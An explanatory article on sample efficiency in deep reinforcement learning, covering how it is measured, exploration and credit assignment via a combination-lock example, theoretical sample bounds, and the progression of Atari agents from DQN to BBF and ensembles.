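# Sample efficiency in deep reinforcement learning and what it means for safe deployment

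## What sample efficiency is and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results, without being shown the right action. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network, which is a mathematical function with very many adjustable settings, chooses the actions or guides the choice. Researchers have used the method to train robot controllers and programs that play Go, StarCraft II and Atari games.

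Sample efficiency is a measure of how little practice an algorithm needs. Poor sample efficiency is the best-known weakness of deep reinforcement learning. DQN, the Atari-playing program that made DeepMind's name in 2015, practised each game for the equivalent of 38 days, while the professional testers used as the human benchmark had practised for about two hours. In a computer game, the extra practice mostly means more electricity and a longer wait. On a robot or a car, it happens in real time, wears out hardware and can hurt somebody.

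### The learning loop

A guest working out the shower in a strange house feels the water, turns the tap, waits and feels the water again. In reinforcement learning terms, the guest is the *agent* and the shower is the *environment*. One turn of the tap, with its result, is a *step*. A whole shower, from opening the tap to closing it, is an *episode*. The comfort of the water at each moment is the *reward*, which has to be a single number, and the total comfort over the whole shower is the *return*. The guest's rule for turning the tap based on how the water feels is the *policy*. Learning means changing the policy to increase the return.

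The pipes are long, so hot water arrives about ten seconds after the guest turns the tap. A guest who judges each turn by the temperature a moment later will turn the tap too far and get scalded. Many algorithms handle such delays by learning a *value function*, an estimate of the return to expect from a situation, or from a particular action taken in it. When the guest has just turned the tap to hot and the water is still lukewarm, the reward is low but the value is high.

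Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. If r is the reward at each step and γ (gamma, the discount factor) is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, the return from step t onward is

G(t) = r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …

A reward that comes a hundred steps late keeps about 37 per cent of its weight when γ is 0.99 but practically none when γ is 0.9, so in the second case the agent has no reason to work towards it. The value of an action is the expected G after taking it and following the policy from then on.

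This works only if the guest sometimes tries a tap position whose effect is still unknown. Doing so is called *exploration*, and it accounts for much of the experience needed to learn.

The guest can also learn in two different ways. In *model-free* learning, the guest picks up a habit, such as giving the tap a quarter turn to the left when the water is lukewarm, without knowing why it works. In *model-based* learning, the guest learns how the shower responds, including the ten-second delay, and uses that to predict the effect of a turn before touching the tap. A good model can replace a lot of trial and error, but a wrong one leads the guest to make mistakes with confidence.

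### Fixing the score or fixing the budget

Experience is measured in steps, but Atari researchers often count *frames*, the individual images of the game. The games run at 60 frames a second and an agent usually chooses an action every fourth frame, so 100,000 steps are 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play. Comparing two papers requires knowing which unit each one uses, because confusing them produces a fourfold error.

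The definition used from here on comes from Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*. Choose a task and a score, count the samples (here steps or frames) that an algorithm needs to reach that score, and take the inverse:

sample efficiency = 1 / (samples needed to reach the chosen score on the chosen task)

An algorithm that reaches a given score on a task in 50 million frames is twice as sample-efficient as one that takes 100 million. This comparison is specific to the task and the score, so the ranking may change if either does.

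The alternative is to fix the amount of experience and compare scores. Atari 100K, a popular test of this kind, allows 100,000 steps on each of 26 games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) uses it to compare BBF, a strong model-free algorithm, with a group of five BBF networks that pool their estimates. Scores are human-normalised, so that random play is 0 and an average human tester is 1. The single network averaged 0.84 and the group of five averaged 0.96 over the middle half of all runs.

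That is an improvement, but its size is unclear because the last 0.12 may be the easy part of the games or the hard part. We also can't tell from the two scores how many more steps the single network would have needed to catch up. Dorner therefore fixes the score and compares the number of samples needed to reach it. Points get harder or easier to win as play improves, differently in every game, so doubling the score need not mean doubling the skill. With the score fixed, an algorithm that needs twice as many samples is half as sample-efficient.

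A fixed budget also affects which tasks researchers choose. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, point out that a tight budget encourages work on games where exploration is easy, and that some games may be impossible to learn from scratch in two hours of play. Success on a small budget also does not predict success on a large one. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) reports large experiments in which the ranking of algorithms did not hold consistently across different amounts of data, and concludes that a line of research had drawn wrong conclusions as a result.

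Fixing the score also has drawbacks, because someone has to choose it and an algorithm that never reaches it gets no measurement. It is still the better way to measure how much experience a given skill requires, which is what matters for a robot.

### Experience, computing and elapsed time

Training time, as in the common claim that an agent "learned in twelve hours", indicates very little about how much experience the agent used. Dorner lists both the frames and the training time for four Atari agents, all from DeepMind. The playing times in the column below are calculated from the frame counts at 60 frames a second.

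| Agent | Published | Frames per game | Same play at normal speed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | February 2015 | 200 million | 38.6 days | 9.5 days |
| Ape-X | March 2018 | 22.8 billion | 12 years | 5 days |
| R2D2 | September 2018 | 37.5 billion | 20 years | 5 days |
| MuZero | November 2019 | 20 billion | 10.6 years | 12 hours |

MuZero used a hundred times as many frames as DQN in about a nineteenth of the time. Most of the speed came from hardware. Ape-X and R2D2 ran on hundreds of processor cores, and MuZero ran on tens of specialised chips. A single Atari simulator can produce more than 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the normal speed of the game, and a laboratory can run many simulators at once. By 2019, researchers had cut the price of a billion frames in DM Lab, another simulated world, to 25 dollars.

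The table shows how much experience each agent used, which can be more than it needed. Laboratories used billions of frames because frames were easy to generate. MuZero also played far better than DQN, and Dorner notes that MuZero reached a median of more than seven times the human testers' score after only 200 million frames.

A physical robot can only collect experience in real time. About the only way to collect it faster is to add robots, and ten robots collect ten times as much as one at ten times the price. The alternative is to use more computation to learn more from each step. Many algorithms store past steps and train on them repeatedly, and the *replay ratio* is the number of network updates for each new step collected. DQN made one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25. Recent sample-efficient agents use 2, 8 or more.

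Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured this exchange of computing for experience on 12 simulated control tasks. For a fixed score, with σ as the replay ratio, the data requirement followed

D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α

where α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. More updates per step shrink the second term, but D_min stays, a floor set by the difficulty of the task. Some invented numbers give the feel of it. Let the floor be 100,000 steps, β be 400,000 and α be 1. At one update per step the agent needs 500,000 steps. At eight updates per step it needs 150,000, but the updates have risen from 500,000 to 1.2 million. Another doubling of the ratio would save only 25,000 steps.

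At a high replay ratio, the network can overfit (fit the stored steps too closely) and can also lose its ability to keep learning. Rybkin and colleagues had to reduce the size of each update and the number of stored samples in it as the ratio rose. With those adjustments, curves fitted to some of their runs predicted the results of held-back runs. They used fairly small networks and worked only in simulation.

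They also write the total cost of training as C + δ·D, where C is computing, D is data, and δ is the cost of a unit of data. I think much of the practical disagreement about sample efficiency comes down to the value of δ. It is close to zero in an Atari simulator, where it makes sense to use many frames, and very large on a surgical robot. The five-network agent of Feigenbaum and colleagues used about eight times the computing of the single network for its 0.12, which is a poor trade in a simulator but possibly a very good one on hardware.

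### How fast sample efficiency has improved

Dorner also tried to measure the trend by collecting published training curves, reading off how many samples each algorithm needed to reach a given score, and fitting an exponential curve to the best result available at each date. On the 57 standard Atari games, sample efficiency in reaching DQN's median score doubled about every 11 months. For the scores of three stronger algorithms, the doubling times were 10, 15 and 18 months. On simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, doubling times ranged from 5 to 24 months when the agent received exact positions and speeds, and from about 4 to 9 months when it received only images.

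The most experience that any project used per Atari game grew even faster over the same years, from 200 million frames in 2015 to 90 billion in 2020, doubling about every seven months. At 60 frames a second, that is a rise from 38.6 days of play to more than 47 years (Dorner gives the starting point as 38.6 hours, but the correct unit is days). Record scores rose about twice as fast with no limit on frames as they did at 200 million, so Dorner attributes roughly half of the progress in scores to the use of more samples.

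These figures are rough estimates of past progress. Dorner did not rerun any algorithms and could not tune the older ones for sample efficiency, so part of the trend may reflect researchers starting to care about it. Rainbow, an existing algorithm, became more than ten times as efficient on small sample budgets once people adjusted its settings, chiefly by updating the network more often. The learning curves were noisy, and DQN's fell short of its reported final score by more than most, which may make later algorithms look better by comparison. Popular benchmarks are also likely to be the ones where progress was fast. The sample counts exclude experience used for tuning and failed versions, and the study did not cover real robots or transfer from simulators.

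The curves also cannot continue for long. If the curve for the walking figure were naively extended, the agent would be learning from a single sample within six and a half years, which Dorner calls most likely impossible.

No later study appears to have repeated Dorner's analysis. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) still cites Dorner for reinforcement learning and notes that few such studies exist. The research group Epoch AI maintains *AI software progress*, a running account that tracks savings in computing rather than in experience.

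The closest thing to an update is a single comparison. Agent57, a 2020 DeepMind program, was the first to beat the human baseline on all 57 Atari games, and it took 78 billion frames. Kapturowski and colleagues did the same in 390 million frames, 200 times fewer. The 200-fold figure depends on the last game each agent mastered. Game by game, the saving ranged from 9-fold to 721-fold, with a median of 35-fold. Even the median is far larger than Dorner's Atari trend predicts for a gap of two and a half years, but Agent57's designers had used more frames to achieve generality, which left a lot of room for improvement.

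### Three needs for experience

Sample efficiency as Dorner defines it measures only how much experience an agent needs to learn the task. A system that has to work among people also needs experience for two other purposes.

An agent may have to learn without accidents, in which case the relevant measure is how many accidents it has during training, rather than how many actions it takes. Faster learning often helps, since fewer trials give fewer chances to go wrong, but an algorithm can also learn fast by taking risks as it explores, and so have more accidents per thousand steps. Dorner suggests that a reasonable starting policy, from simulation or from imitating people, would leave less need for humans to step in and prevent catastrophes.

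After learning stops, somebody has to validate the policy by showing that it is safe. Showing a given low failure rate takes as many test trials for a policy learned in an hour as for one learned in a year, and the rarer the failure, the more trials it takes. Retraining the network produces a different policy, for which the old test results are weaker evidence. The worst failures of self-driving cars have to be very rare, so the number of test miles needed to show that the cars are safe is itself a problem.

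## A combination lock, and why trial and error is expensive

An agent can spend most of its experience looking for its first reward. The amount of experience this takes is easy to calculate in a toy problem small enough to solve on paper.

Suppose a lock has two buttons, A and B, and opens after 20 correct presses in a row. The combination is chosen at random and never changes. A wrong press turns on a red light and ends the episode. The only reward is 1, for opening the lock. Researchers use problems like this, which they call combination locks or chains, to test how well algorithms explore.

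### One success in a million episodes

An agent that presses at random opens the lock with probability (1/2)^20, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. Half of the episodes end at the first press, but the agent still makes about two million presses before it gets a reward. Only one episode in 1,024 gets past the tenth press.

Now suppose the agent keeps a notebook. When the red light comes on, the agent writes down the position and the button, and next time it presses the other button at that position. It can't fail twice at the same position, so it fails at most 20 times, and 10 times on average. In the worst case it opens the lock in episode 21, after 230 presses. Adding a twenty-first position would double the random agent's wait but add at most one failure for the notebook agent.

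Two classic algorithms, E³ and R-MAX, work much like the notebook, steering the agent towards actions it has not tried enough. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that the number of samples such algorithms need to solve a chain of this kind grows only as a power of the chain's length.

Deep reinforcement learning agents seldom keep a table of the situations they have visited, because it would need a row for every situation and a robot's camera rarely produces the same image twice. They can count visits to similar situations instead, but this usually means training extra networks. *Counteractive RL* (Korkmaz, 2026) notes that many leading algorithms still use a simple rule called ε-greedy. With a small probability ε, the agent takes a random action. Otherwise, it takes the action it currently rates highest.

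Some algorithms can direct their exploration without a table. Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019), in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*, built a "diabolical" lock with 100 positions and 10 buttons, which random play opens once in 10^100 episodes. The agent received a scrambled, noisy list of numbers instead of its position, and the press that took it off the right path gave a misleading reward of 0.1 half of the time. Their algorithm, HOMER, learns which observations come from the same situation, trains policies to reach each situation, and explores onward from there. It consistently found a near-optimal policy, while the standard algorithms they tried failed.

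HOMER's guarantee assumes that a small number of hidden situations produce everything the agent sees, and that no two of them ever produce the same observation. *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (2023) points out that the noise in the diabolical lock strictly breaks the second condition. HOMER therefore did somewhat better on the lock than its theory guarantees. Images from a camera in a busy street would be far from meeting either condition.

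### The policy gradient and the problem of credit

Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms improve the policy by following the *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the network's settings raises the expected return fastest. In its simplest form it is

∇J(θ) = E[ G · Σ ∇log π(a_t | s_t) ]

Here θ is the network's settings, J(θ) is the expected return, and π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy takes action a_t in situation s_t. G is the return of the whole episode, the sum runs over its steps, E is the average over episodes, and ∇ is the list of slopes, one per setting. The agent plays some episodes, averages the bracket over them, and moves θ a little in the direction of that average, which makes actions from episodes with a high return more likely.

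On the lock, G is zero in every failed episode, so the estimate is exactly zero until the first success. The agent keeps its initial random policy until then, even if that takes 500,000 episodes.

Even the exact gradient would hardly help. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number θ per position, makes the right press with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), and starts with every θ at zero. The slope with respect to each θ is then about one two-millionth. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves a general version for a chain with four actions. If the policy gives the right action a probability below one quarter at every position, the exact gradient shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer.

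The agent needs nearly all of its experience to reach the first success, and it learns quickly after that. With a step size of 1, a single success raises the chance of the right press from 50 to 62 per cent at each of the 20 positions, which cuts the expected wait for the next success from a million episodes to about 13,000. The second success cuts the wait to about 1,050 and the third to about 220.

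A successful episode on this lock contains only right presses, so every press deserves credit. In most tasks, a good episode also includes wrong actions. Suppose the lock has no red light, the agent always makes all 20 presses, and it receives one point per right press, as a total at the end. An episode that scores 12 now contains eight wrong presses, but the formula multiplies all 20 by the same 12. Working out which actions contributed to the return is called *credit assignment*.

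To learn the first press, the agent has to compare its average score after A with its average score after B. The true difference is one point, but the other 19 presses are still random and add noise with a standard deviation of √(19/4), or about 2.2 points. If the agent tries each button in half of n episodes, the typical error of the comparison is √(19/n) points. Reducing that error to a third of a point takes 171 episodes, or 1,791 if each episode has 200 presses instead of 20.

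The noise grows because the variance of the return builds up step by step. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012) prove in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* that the variance of the return is the variance that the next step introduces plus γ² times the variance of what follows. Practical algorithms reduce the noise by crediting an action only with rewards that come after it, and by subtracting the value function's estimate so that only the difference from the expected result counts. Some noise remains, and the same difficulty arises in training language models that write thousands of words for a single score.

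### Changing one feature at a time

Small changes to the original lock have a very large effect on the number of episodes needed for a first success. The table gives the average, counting the successful episode.

| Lock | Agent | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Presses at random | 1,048,576 |
| Original | Remembers wrong presses | 11 |
| No red light until the end | Never repeats a failed combination | about 524,000 |
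| A reward for each right press | Repeats what paid, guesses the rest | 21 |
| One demonstration | Copies it | 1 |
| Known model | Plans before it starts | 1 |
| Similar lock already solved, 3 positions differ | Starts from the old combination, remembers wrong presses | 4 |

If the red light comes on only at the end of the episode, the notebook becomes almost useless. The agent learns that a combination was wrong but not where it went wrong, so it can only cross that combination off a list of a million.

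Rewarding each right press removes the long wait without any notebook, because the agent gets its first reward after two episodes on average and can build on it. But somebody has to know which presses are right. If they reward the wrong presses, the agent learns the wrong thing faster, which is the trap Misra and colleagues built into their lock with the 0.1.

A demonstration shows all 20 presses at once. This works so well here because the lock always starts in the same place and responds in the same way. A robot that copies a person, however, will eventually drift into a position that the person never showed it.

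An agent that already has a model of the lock can compute the combination and open the real lock on its first attempt. In most tasks, the agent first has to learn the model from experience, as the Minecraft agents covered later do.

How much a similar lock helps depends on how similar it is and how the agent uses what it knows. Consider a policy gradient agent that starts by pressing the old combination with 90 per cent probability at each position. If three positions have changed, it opens the new lock about once in 6,000 episodes, compared with once in a million for an agent starting from scratch. If all 20 have changed, it succeeds once in 10^20 episodes, far less often than if it had started from scratch.

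### What theory proves

For problems small enough to list every situation, theorists know almost exactly how many samples learning takes in the worst case. Suppose the agent can query a simulator anywhere, asking what happens after any action in any situation without having to play its way there. Up to a constant and a logarithm, the number of queries it needs is

S·A / ((1 − γ)³ · ε²)

S is the number of situations (called states), A is the number of actions, γ is the discount factor, and ε is how far the learned policy's value may fall short of the best possible. Each reward is between 0 and 1. Azar and colleagues proved a bound of this order in 2012 for estimating action values. In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen (2026) prove it for finding a good policy at every useful level of accuracy. They also prove a matching lower bound for algorithms that decide in advance how often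 to try each action.

The formula comes from the way errors build up. If the agent samples each action n times in each situation, the error in its estimated values is about √(1/((1 − γ)³·n)). Setting this error equal to ε, solving for n, and multiplying by the S·A situation-action pairs gives the formula. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

The discount factor has the largest effect. Rewards matter for roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. For γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, and the cube of 100 is a million. The million is partly due to the units, because the largest possible return is also 100. If ε is a fixed percentage of the largest return instead of a fixed number of points, two of the three powers cancel and the factor falls to 100.

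For the lock, with 20 positions, a dead end and an open state, the formula gives 176 million samples at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.5. The notebook agent needs at most 230 presses. The bound is so much larger because it covers every problem of that size, including ones where the same press leads to different places by chance and the agent must estimate the odds. On the lock, a press in a given position always leads to the same place, so the agent can learn the result from one try.

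The formula is also useless for images, since S becomes astronomically large. A neural network avoids this problem by generalising from situations it has seen to similar ones. Researchers hope that a good *representation*, a short list of the features that matter in each situation, will make it possible to learn from few trials however many situations there are.

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows that a good representation may not be enough. Its hard case is a tree of two-way choices with a reward at one of the ends, like a combination lock that gives no feedback until the full combination is entered. Each situation has a list of d features, chosen so that the lists for different situations are almost at right angles. This is possible because a space with a modest number of dimensions has room for a vast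 number of such directions. A weighted sum of the features can then predict every value almost correctly, using the rewarded situation's own features as the weights. But the agent does not know which situation that is, and can find out only by trying the ends of the tree.

If T is the episode length and δ is the largest prediction error, the agent needs at least on the order of min(S, 2^T, exp(dδ²/16)) episodes to get within half a point of the best return with 90 per cent probability. This bound becomes exponential in T once δ is around √(T/d) or more. It holds even if the agent knows where every action leads and only the reward is unknown. A companion result shows that the agent still needs on the order of min(2^T, 2^d) episodes when the features represent the best policy perfectly and with a clear margin. In that setting, an agent that can watch an expert does not need exponentially many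 episodes.

Du and colleagues left open whether features that give the best action values exactly would be enough. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) showed in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that they are not, because even with a simulator, the number of queries needed can be exponential in the number of features, d, or in the episode length, whichever is smaller. Their construction relies on an enormous number of actions and on random rewards at the last step. When nothing is random, an earlier algorithm by Wen and Van Roy learns after at most d mistaken episodes.

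*TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) showed that the problem is hard even with far fewer actions, as long as their number grows about as fast as the smaller of d^(1/4) and T^(1/2). But if the number of actions stays fixed, several versions of the problem become tractable.

These lower bounds also apply to neural networks, which can represent everything a weighted sum can. They prove that some tasks take impractically many samples to learn even with good features, but they do not show that any task people care about is one of them.

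### Why deep reinforcement learning often beats the worst case

In the Atari game Freeway, the player chooses among three actions. The worst-case bound for learning the first 50 steps of the game is about 10^25 steps of experience, but DQN and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy gradient algorithm) each learn to play those 50 steps perfectly in under 1.5 million steps of experience.

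In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan set out to explain such gaps. They took 155 tasks from Atari, Procgen (a set of computer-generated games) and MiniGrid (simple grid mazes), shortened them where necessary to at most 200 steps, and used a program to list every situation in each one. That let them calculate the theoretical bounds exactly and compare them with how PPO and DQN performed in five million steps.

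The study found that in 104 of its 155 tasks, an agent can play perfectly by choosing, at each step, the action that would turn out best on average if it played at random from then on. PPO solved 80 of those 104 tasks and only 15 of the other 51. Random play usually finishes a game badly, but the results are often good enough to show which first move was better.

The *effective horizon* turns this into a number. Imagine a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions from the current situation, finishes each one m times with random play, and adopts the first action of the best sequence. Then it moves on to the next decision. Over an episode of T steps this takes T²·A^k·m steps of experience, which equals T²·A^H if

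H = k + log_A(m)

H is the effective horizon, calculated from the k and m that need the fewest samples to give the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best policy. It replaces the full length T in the exponent of the worst-case bound.

On the original lock, random play after a right first press succeeds once in 2^19 attempts, and after a wrong one it never succeeds. Detecting that difference takes around half a million attempts, so H is about 20, no better than the full length of the lock. If each right press earns a point, a few attempts are enough and H is small. H stays small even if the points are given only at the end, because the random play continues to the end. In the Freeway example, H is at most 10.2, which puts the bound at about 180 million steps. That is still over a hundred times too high, but much closer than 10^25.

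The rank correlation between the effective-horizon bound and the experience needed was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, across the tasks that each algorithm solved. For the worst-case bound, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.15. The amounts of experience that PPO and DQN needed correlated with each other at 0.77, so the effective-horizon bound ranks tasks about as well as running the other algorithm would. It was worse at predicting how much adding intermediate rewards would help, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, and an older measure did better for DQN.

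The effective horizon is more useful for explaining results afterwards than for predicting them, because calculating it requires a complete list of situations, which nobody has for a robot. It also leaves out generalisation. Games are probably a favourable sample, because their designers tend to award points along the way. A robot whose only feedback is whether it finished the job faces a problem more like the combination lock.

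The original tests covered only tasks where nothing happens by chance. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added chance by making the games repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. They also built an algorithm, SQIRL, that explores at random beyond the steps it has already learned and uses a neural network to estimate which actions work best when followed by random play. SQIRL found the best policy in 85 per cent of the tasks where PPO and DQN both did, and in none of the tasks where both failed.

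## Atari games, from 38 days of play to two hours

DQN played each Atari game for the equivalent of 38.6 days. By 2021, a program called EfficientZero was getting similar average scores from less than two hours of play. Much of the reduction came from training more on each step of experience, which worked only once researchers had found ways to stop the extra training from ruining the network.

### How DQN learns

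DQN builds on an older method, Q-learning, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s. If the estimates were exactly right, the agent could play perfectly by always taking the action with the highest value. They would also satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow it.

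Because early estimates are wrong, the agent corrects them after each step. It uses what just happened to calculate r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), called the *Bellman target*, and moves Q(s, a) towards it. Suppose an agent playing Pong values a move at 0.40, gets no reward for it, and values the best next move at 0.60. With γ at 0.99, the target is 0.594, which is 0.194 above the old estimate. If the agent moves a tenth of the way to the target, the new estimate is about 0.42.

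Because the target contains another estimate, a reward is slow to affect the values of earlier actions. If an agent has opened the 20-press combination lock once and keeps replaying that episode from the first press to the last, the first pass gives a value only to the last press, the second pass reaches the press before it, and the opening press gets a value only on the twentieth. Many agents speed this up with *multi-step* targets, which add up the real rewards of the next n steps before adding an estimate. With n at 10, two passes are enough. The drawback is that the stored rewards come from an older policy, which may have played those ten steps badly.

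DQN uses a neural network instead of a table of values. The network takes recent frames as input and outputs one value per joystick action. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate and the Bellman target. *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency* (Kielak, 2019) gives two reasons why this is difficult. First, the same network produces both the estimate and the target, so every correction also moves the target, and the estimates can diverge. Second, successive steps of a game are nearly identical, while neural networks learn best from varied examples.

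DQN gets round the moving target with a *target network*, a frozen copy that calculates the targets. It gets round the repetition with a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps. The full procedure is a loop:

1. The agent picks an action with the ε-greedy rule.
2. It stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in the replay buffer.
3. After every fourth step, it draws 32 stored steps at random, calculates their targets with the target network, and makes one update to the main network.
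4. At regular intervals, it replaces the target network with a fresh copy of the main one.

Over 200 million frames, DQN takes 50 million steps and makes 12.5 million updates. Each update uses 32 steps, so DQN trains on each step about eight times.

The maximum in the target also causes errors because it tends to pick whichever action the network overrates. If a game has 18 actions that are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.8. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that worsens this overestimation. When an action earns a reward, the network also raises the value of the same action in the next situation, because the two situations look similar. The maximum then picks that action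 again, which pushes the first estimate higher still. If the agent keeps replaying one rewarded step, the estimated value of that step can climb to r/(1 − γ), or 100 points for a one-point reward when γ is 0.99.

### The two-hour test

Atari 100K allows an agent 111 minutes of play per game, a five-hundredth of what DQN had. Feigenbaum and colleagues describe its 26 games as not requiring advanced exploration or memory.

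Kaiser and colleagues introduced the test in 2019 along with SimPLe, an agent that learns to predict the next frames of a game and then practises inside its own predictions. After every 6,400 real steps, SimPLe practised for at least 800,000 simulated steps. It easily beat Rainbow, a descendant of DQN that combines six improvements, which looked like good evidence that learning a model of the game reduces the real play an agent needs.

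Kielak suspected that SimPLe had simply trained more. Rainbow normally makes one update every four steps. At the same rate, SimPLe's imagined steps would add up to about 31 updates per real step, though they can't contain more information about the game than the real steps they were derived from. Kielak therefore gave Rainbow eight updates per step, shortened its exploration phase and some other schedules to suit a short run, and tested it on the same 26 games.

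The retuned Rainbow and SimPLe won 13 games each, but Rainbow's median score was higher by more than 10 percentage points of human performance. On Freeway, the game with SimPLe's largest reported gain in sample efficiency, Rainbow scored 25 and SimPLe scored 16.7. Rainbow finished training within a day on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

So the comparison with standard Rainbow had overstated SimPLe's advantage, although a tie with the retuned Rainbow does not prove that SimPLe's model was useless. SimPLe scored nearly three times as much as the retuned Rainbow on Crazy Climber and beat it 12.8 to 1.3 on Pong, while the retuned Rainbow scored about 12 times as much on Kangaroo. If both agents had gained only from extra updates, we might expect them to do well on more of the same games.

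### Training more without ruining the network

Raising the replay ratio further makes the network fit the first few thousand steps so closely that it learns poorly from later ones. Nikishin and colleagues described the problem in 2022 and proposed the crude fix of periodically resetting the network's last layers to random values. The agent keeps its replay buffer through each reset, so it can relearn everything from its stored steps with more computing but no new play. In 2023, D'Oro and colleagues also moved the earlier layers 20 per cent of the way towards random values at each reset, which let them use replay ratios as high as 16 without losing performance.

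Another improvement gives the network more to learn from each step. Most steps in a game bring no reward, and a reward is only one number. An agent called SPR (self-predictive representations) also learns to predict its own internal summary of the coming screens from the current screen and the actions taken. This gives it something to learn even from steps without a reward.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) compared these agents by interquartile mean, the average human-normalised score over the middle half of all runs. Data-Efficient Rainbow, a retuned version broadly similar to Kielak's, scored 0.18. SPR scored 0.34, and SR-SPR, which adds resets and a higher replay ratio, scored 0.63.

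Agents may be able to learn much more from their stored experience. Glen Berseth, of the Université de Montréal, compared agents' learned policies with the best 5 per cent of the episodes they had produced during training. On Atari games including Asterix and Battle Zone, the policies scored well below those episodes. More training did not close the gap, and a bonus for exploring widened it. Some of the best episodes were no doubt lucky, but luck is not the whole explanation, because DQN also fell far short of its own best episode in a miniature Space Invaders with all chance removed.

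### EfficientZero and BBF

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) returned to learned models with EfficientZero, a version of MuZero, the DeepMind agent that played 20 billion frames per game. MuZero turns the screen into an internal state and learns to predict the reward and the next internal state for any action. Before each move, it uses these predictions to search a tree of possible futures. It extends the tree one branch at a time, favouring actions that look good or that it has rarely tried, and counts how often it visits each first move. The most visited moves are usually better than the network's first guess, so the counts also serve as training targets for the policy.

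MuZero did badly when trained on two hours of play, so Ye and colleagues made three changes to it to create EfficientZero. MuZero's model learns only from rewards, values and move choices, which amount to very few numbers per step. One of the changes was to also compare each predicted state with the state computed from the real next screen, which adds at least several hundred numbers per step. SPR uses a similar idea.

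The second change is that EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next several steps, without predicting exactly when it will arrive. The exact timing can be hard to predict. When the ball in Pong is heading past a motionless paddle, for example, the player will clearly lose the point, but it is hard to say on which frame.

The third deals with old recordings, in which a weaker policy chose the moves. EfficientZero takes the first few rewards from the recording and uses its current model to estimate the value of what follows.

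EfficientZero reached a mean score of 1.94 times the human level and a median of 1.09. DQN needed 500 times as much data to reach a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96.

Schwarzer and colleagues then reached the same level without planning in a learned model. Their agent, BBF, started from SR-SPR and replaced DQN's small network, which has three image-processing layers, with a 15-layer one four times as wide as usual. When they enlarged the SR-SPR network without making other changes, its performance collapsed.

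BBF needed stronger measures against overfitting. It resets every 40,000 updates, which at eight updates per step is every 5,000 steps, or five and a half minutes of play. Each reset moves the early layers halfway towards random values, and weight decay constantly pulls the network's settings towards zero. After a reset, the multi-step target shrinks from ten steps to three, because longer targets speed up learning but are less accurate. Meanwhile, the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997, which extends how far ahead the agent counts rewards from roughly two seconds of play to 22.

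Schwarzer and colleagues switched these parts off one at a time and found that most of them mattered. Removing the self-prediction task also lowered the score substantially.

| Agent | Main addition | Interquartile mean | Games above human level, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-Efficient Rainbow | Retuned settings | 0.183 | 2 |
| SPR | Predicting its own internal states | 0.337 | 6 |
| SR-SPR | Resets and more updates | 0.631 | 9 |
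| EfficientZero | Learned model and tree search | 1.020 | 14 |
| BBF | Larger network, harder resets | 1.045 | 12 |

EfficientZero's figure comes from three runs per game, so its difference from BBF's means little. EfficientZero needed far more hardware, training for eight and a half hours on four GPUs and about 512 CPU cores, while BBF trained for ten hours on half a GPU and a single CPU.

BBF and EfficientZero both reuse experience far more than DQN, which trained on each step eight times. BBF makes eight updates per step, each using 32 stored steps, so it trains on every step about 256 times. EfficientZero makes only 1.2 updates per step, but each uses 256 stored steps, so it trains on every step about 307 times.

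### Scores in 2026

Feigenbaum and colleagues tried to improve on BBF by averaging the estimates of an ensemble of networks. If five networks make independent errors, the error of their mean is less than half that of a single network. In the example with 18 worthless actions, averaging would cut the overestimate from 1.8 to about 0.8. Networks that train on the same game do not make fully independent errors, so Feigenbaum and colleagues gave each one its own replay buffer and its own priorities for choosing steps from it.

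They compared three agents, with five runs per game:

| Agent | Adjustable settings | Interquartile mean | Computing, relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| BBF, merely enlarged | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.03 |
| Five BBF networks | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.11 |

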